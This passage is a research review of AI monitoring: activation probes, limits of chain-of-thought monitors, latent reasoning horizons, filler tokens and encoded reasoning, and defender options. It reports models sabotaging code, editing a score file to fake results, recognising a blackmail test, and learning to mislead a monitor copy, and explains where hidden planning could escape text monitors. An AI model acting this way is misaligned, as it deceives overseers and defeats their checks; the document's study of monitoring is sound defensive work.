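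Finally, the model may not use what the probe decodes, as with the rhymes that probes could predict at line breaks. In a subtler case, Gilg and colleagues could almost completely control which of two tasks Gemma chose by adding their probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Yet removing the direction everywhere left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so the model could evidently choose without it. A monitor can still use a signal the model doesn't need, as long as the signal keeps matching the behaviour. But models can be trained to defeat probes, so a probe needs retesting whenever the model changes.

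### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to detect when Gemma 3 27B is about to choose the harmful task out of two, and to get the warning before the reply begins. The auditor can base most of the steps on Gilg and colleagues' measurements, but the threshold figures here are invented.

The auditor first prints the tokens. The prompt describes task A and task B and ends with "Complete one of these tasks." Gemma's template names the assistant "model", so the prompt ends like this:

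| Position, counting back from the reply | Token |
|---|---|
| −6 | "." |
| −5 | End-of-turn marker |
| −4 | Line break |
| −3 | Start-of-turn marker |
| −2 | "model" |
| −1 | Line break |

The target is a decision, so the template tokens are natural candidates because they can all draw on both tasks. Gilg and colleagues compared probes at positions −5, −2 and −1, and the probes' correlations with the model's preferences differed by less than 0.01. The auditor can therefore choose the end-of-turn marker at −5, which is easy to find by its token ID. Gilg and colleagues also tested this position by patching.

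The next choice is the layer. Gilg and colleagues' probes were most accurate from about layer 26 to layer 35, and layer 32 was best at the end-of-turn marker. They trained on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to choose settings and kept 1,000 for testing. Holding out whole topics lowered the correlation only from 0.87 to 0.83, so the probe was not just recognising topics. Their probe predicts how much the model likes a single task, so the auditor should train a new one on pairs of tasks, with the model's actual choice as the label, and check that layer 32 still works well.

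To set the threshold, the auditor collects 2,000 new prompts where the model chose the harmless task and sorts their probe scores. Placing the threshold just below the 20th-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a separate test set, the rate is still about 1%, and the probe flags 210 (70%) of the 300 prompts where the model chose the harmful task. The auditor uses a separate set because a threshold tends to perform better on the data used to set it. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on the same steps they tested, so their detection rates at 1% false alarms may be slightly too high.

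How useful a warning is depends on how rare the behaviour is. If the model chooses the harmful task in 100 of 100,000 conversations, the probe catches 70 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one warning in 15 is correct. That may be good enough to select conversations for closer inspection, but not to block replies automatically.

The last step is to check the position by patching. Gilg and colleagues ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the vectors at the end-of-turn marker and the line break after it from one run into the other. Patching the line break alone had no effect. Patching both positions at every layer reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. The table shows the effect of patching one layer at a time.

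| Layer patched | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Almost none |
| 25 to 27 | Rising |
| 28 to 34 | More than half |
| 35 to 39 | Almost none |

A probe at layer 32 passes the check. A probe at layer 38 would decode the preference almost as well but would fail the check, because by that layer attention has already moved the relevant information from the marker to later tokens.

In further tests on 200 prompts, patching the marker reversed 84% of choices when both runs contained the same tasks. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered this only to 75%, but replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. The marker therefore seems to encode both which task the model prefers and whether that task came first or second. An auditor who always put the harmful task second could end up with a probe that detects position, so the training prompts should use both orders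 equally.

The auditor has to repeat all of this for another model. In Qwen3.5-122B, the role name and the last template token were slightly better positions than the end-of-turn marker, and the probes were even more accurate than Gemma's. But in a test with only 10 pairs of tasks, steering along the probe's direction hardly affected the model's choices. Qwen may not use this direction, or changing a single layer may have too little effect in a mixture-of-experts model.

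## What a monitor that reads only text can miss

A text monitor needs only the transcript, unlike a probe, which needs the model's activations. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the written reasoning and the reply and flags anything suspicious, so that software can block the reply or a person can review it.

### The case for reading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested whether monitors could detect behavior such as using a planted hint or cheating on a coding task. In almost all of the 24 test environments, monitors that read the model's written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models often write openly about what they are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

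They give two reasons why models think out loud. Models tend to do so even when the task doesn't require it, though further training could remove this tendency. Some tasks are also too hard for a model to do without writing.

The argument from necessity has four steps. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to an outside computer, probably take a lot of planning. Planning requires somewhere to keep intermediate results. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through tokens it writes. Finally, models learn to write these tokens from human text, so people can usually understand them.

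Even if every step holds, the written part may look harmless, because a model could write down the innocent parts of a plan and work out the rest in its activations. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the worst harms need much reasoning, since a model trusted with important decisions could do damage with one short action.

Tests of models from 2025 mostly support the argument when tasks are hard. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. A row of dots would score 0 on coverage. The study graded only responses with correct answers to hard questions, where the model must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere.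 Five models each averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage.

High coverage means the text contains enough reasoning to reach the answer. It doesn't rule out other processing, because a second calculation that isn't in the text would leave the score unchanged. Emmons and colleagues say the scores measure how models behave by default, and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

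In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a probe predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations at each point in the reasoning, while a text monitor tried to infer the answers from the words so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, well before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began with low accuracy and improved at similar rates. So a text monitor misses less when the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. But difficulty depends on the model, and larger models settled on their answers to the recall questions earlier than smaller ones did.

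### How much models can do without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and its partners tested how far the necessity argument still holds. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety topics such as reasoning about scheming. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

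The results are time horizons. A model's horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The person may use a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. Ward and colleagues found each horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. If $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls, the curve is

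$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

With a horizon of 3 minutes and an invented steepness of 1, a model would succeed on 91% of 18-second tasks, 50% of 3-minute tasks and 9% of 30-minute tasks. A model will therefore sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon without writing anything.

GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. At the central rate, they grow about 4-fold in two years, with a range of about 2-fold to 21-fold across the interval. If the central trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

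Some of the human times are uncertain. Ward and colleagues used recorded times for some benchmarks, times from small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for the rest. The trend in human time was much the same when they used only questions with measured times. They also measured difficulty without human times, using the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can do in its activations what takes o3-mini about 1,500 written tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days (95% interval 341 to 571).

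The benchmarks include some factual recall, so part of the horizon reflects memory. But models trained to reason in writing may do worse when forced to answer immediately, so Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

With written reasoning, horizons on software tasks have doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as without it. The hardest tasks models can do therefore still depend on writing, as the necessity argument requires. But a monitor can miss a harmful plan if the model can work it out without writing, even if the model could do much more by writing, and the amount models can do without writing keeps growing. Ward and colleagues think a three-minute horizon might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too short for complex, long-term reasoning about gaining power or colluding with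 other copies of itself.

The best horizon is probably longer now, because the 14 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, whose looped design lets it take more steps before it has to write. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies two things that make models better at reasoning without writing it down: pretraining that improves their text prediction, and certain changes to their architecture. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based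 on tests of unreleased models.

### A side task that leaves no trace

Time horizons measure how well a model does the task it was given, but monitoring also requires knowing whether the model can do something else at the same time. Baherwani and colleagues tested a simple case by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers without written reasoning. Under a rule in the system prompt, it had to print "N/A" instead of the answer whenever the true product met a certain arithmetic condition. The model therefore had to check the condition before it wrote anything, and no token in the text recorded the check.

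On the easiest of three conditions, Opus 4.5 followed the rule in 33.5% of the cases where it applied. Using counting as filler raised this to 44.5% without reducing accuracy on the other multiplications. On the two harder conditions, the model succeeded at most 10% of the time, and filler gave no significant gain.

The easiest condition depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the model could check it without working out the product. The success rate also counts only problems that met the condition, so a model could score 100% by always printing "N/A". Qwen3-235B may have come close to doing this. With filler, it went from 0% to 98.8% on the easiest condition, but its multiplication became much less accurate. The result for Opus 4.5 is more convincing because its performance on the main task did not drop.

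Baherwani and colleagues say they do not claim that filler evades a monitor in a realistic misbehaviour setting. The rule was in the system prompt, where a monitor could read it, and the model had no reason to hide that it was following the rule. The experiment shows only that filler can help with a task other than the one the reply appears to address.

### Where undisclosed planning could happen

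A model could do such work at four kinds of token. The table compares them, and the counts are rough.

| Site | Number of positions | What experiments have shown | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | About 5 per message, so about 1,000 in a task with 100 tool calls | Swapping their contents can reverse a refusal or a choice between two tasks | A plan that persists over many turns |
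| Separators | Perhaps one token in ten | Commas pass on sentiment, and line breaks hold a planned rhyme in a few models | A plan that reaches beyond the next line |
| Filler | Usually none, but possibly thousands | Filler improves some answers, holds intermediate results and can help with a side task | Use of filler to hide a harmful goal |
| Ordinary words | Most of the text | Models do arithmetic while copying unrelated text, and signs of a trained-in goal appear at the start of ordinary replies | A long plan that leaves no readable trace |

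Adding any number of template tokens or fixed filler tokens lets an ordinary transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. The model could use these tokens to store a decision or a short plan, but not to carry out a plan with hundreds of dependent steps.

Ordinary words can carry the state of a hidden computation, because the model chooses them and may use them differently from their English meaning. Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands by reading the same tokens as English. For a long hidden plan, an ordinary transformer would have to use words as a kind of code or encode information by varying its filler.

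Some evidence suggests that training can produce a simple code. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that would mislead an untrained copy of the model. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The trained model used the cue word to find the first answer, while the copy followed the argument to the wrong one.

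In another experiment, the model had to solve two problems in turn, and a monitor penalised any reasoning about the second problem that appeared in its work on the first. The model wrote almost nothing of substance about the first problem and still solved 96.5% of the second problems. Replacing its work on the first problem with one random token did not lower its accuracy, so it had not hidden reasoning about the second problem there in harmless-looking text.

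OpenAI found in March 2026 that reasoning models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when researchers told them it was being monitored. Larger models had more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Models may therefore find it easier to write in hidden codes, although a code requires more than control over wording.

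A text monitor can also miss processing at ordinary words, even when the text contains no coded message. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's reply, even when the output looked unremarkable. The lens showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. The researchers already knew about the sabotage, so they could easily recognise those words as signs of it.

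During a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A monitor of the model's actions could also have caught the edit, but the lens reading suggests that the model represented the edit as dishonest and had not simply misunderstood the task.

Test awareness is harder to detect from actions, because a model that recognises a test may behave well. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did when Anthropic suppressed the patterns for such words. A text monitor would have detected only good behaviour in the original run. The suppression may have had other effects on the model,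 but the result is a reason to doubt that it would behave as well in a real situation.

### Options for the defender

Before release, a developer can measure what the model does without written reasoning, both with and without filler, since the gain from filler alone doesn't show what the model can already do without filler. Ward and colleagues say that their tests need little computing power, so the added work is small. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for a more specific test of dangerous capabilities. A developer who relies on text monitoring would need to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning.

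Such a test can show that a risk exists more easily than it can rule one out, because the evaluator might have chosen filler that doesn't help that model, or a prompt that doesn't bring out its full ability. Evaluators should therefore leave a wide margin between the measured horizon and the length of reasoning they consider dangerous.

Developers can also test directly how well monitors work on a new model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's datasets for these tests. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish the results with each new model, and to consider using an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. According to Constantin, developers report such evaluations to the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

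Recording activations helps with later investigations, but full records are large. A model like DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and 7,168 numbers per vector, so one position takes about 430,000 numbers, or 0.86 MB at two bytes each. The table shows the totals for conversations of 2,000 tokens.

| What the developer stores | One conversation | One million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at one template token | 14 kB | 14 GB |
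| All layers at five template tokens | 4.3 MB | 4.3 TB |
| All layers at every token | 1.7 GB | 1,700 TB |
| The token numbers only | 8 kB | 8 GB |

The last row is often enough. If the developer keeps the exact model, running it again on the same tokens reproduces the activations, apart from small numerical differences. The developer can therefore store the tokens of every conversation and recompute activations only for the conversations that need investigation. The stored tokens must include the template, any filler and the full written reasoning, not just a summary shown to the user. Recomputation comes too late to stop a harmful reply, so a live monitor still has to read activations as the model runs.

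Investigators can also learn only a limited amount from the activations. Brauer and colleagues suggest that decoding hidden content that no single word describes may require other tools, such as trained probes. They leave open whether anyone could decode a model trained to avoid detection.

A developer can also limit meaningless output, for example by stopping a reply after a long row of dots. This removes some of the extra token positions where a model could do hidden computation, without affecting most users. But a filter for dots and numbers would miss a list of animal names, and a stricter filter would block replies to people who want a list or a copied passage. Filtering replies also doesn't catch filler in the prompt. And a developer can't remove template tokens, punctuation, or the ordinary words where most of the unseen processing could happen.

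Developers may also have a financial reason to encourage filler. A model can process the tokens in a prompt all at once but has to write its reply one token at a time, so filler in the prompt can be a cheaper way to raise accuracy than written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues add that competitors can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the text. They expect developers to start training models to reason this way.

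Developers can instead make a model write more. OpenAI found in 2025 that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that a smaller model with more written reasoning could be easier to monitor than a larger one with less and nearly as capable. OpenAI calls the lost capability or extra computation a "monitorability tax". A smaller model does less computation at each token, which leaves less room for reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

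Probes can catch some of the harmful plans that a text monitor misses. If a text monitor catches 80% of harmful plans, a probe catches 70%, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% and catch 94%. If the probe catches only plans that the text monitor already catches, the total stays at 80%. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. Developers should therefore choose a probe for how much it adds when the text looks harmless, even if another probe is more accurate overall.

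A probe that reads only template tokens would need little computation, but it could miss information spread over a long reply. In Goodfire's experiment, probes that combined many tokens predicted the final answer to the recall questions with 88% accuracy, averaged over the full reasoning. Probes that read a single token reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Goodfire reports that even the larger probes add very little computation.

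Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system can easily generate another reply instead of just blocking the flagged one. After an alarm, the system can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and give the monitor the reasoning that the model writes in response. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this made misbehaviour easier to detect, especially when the model had written little reasoning the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given only the model's answer, without the new reasoning.
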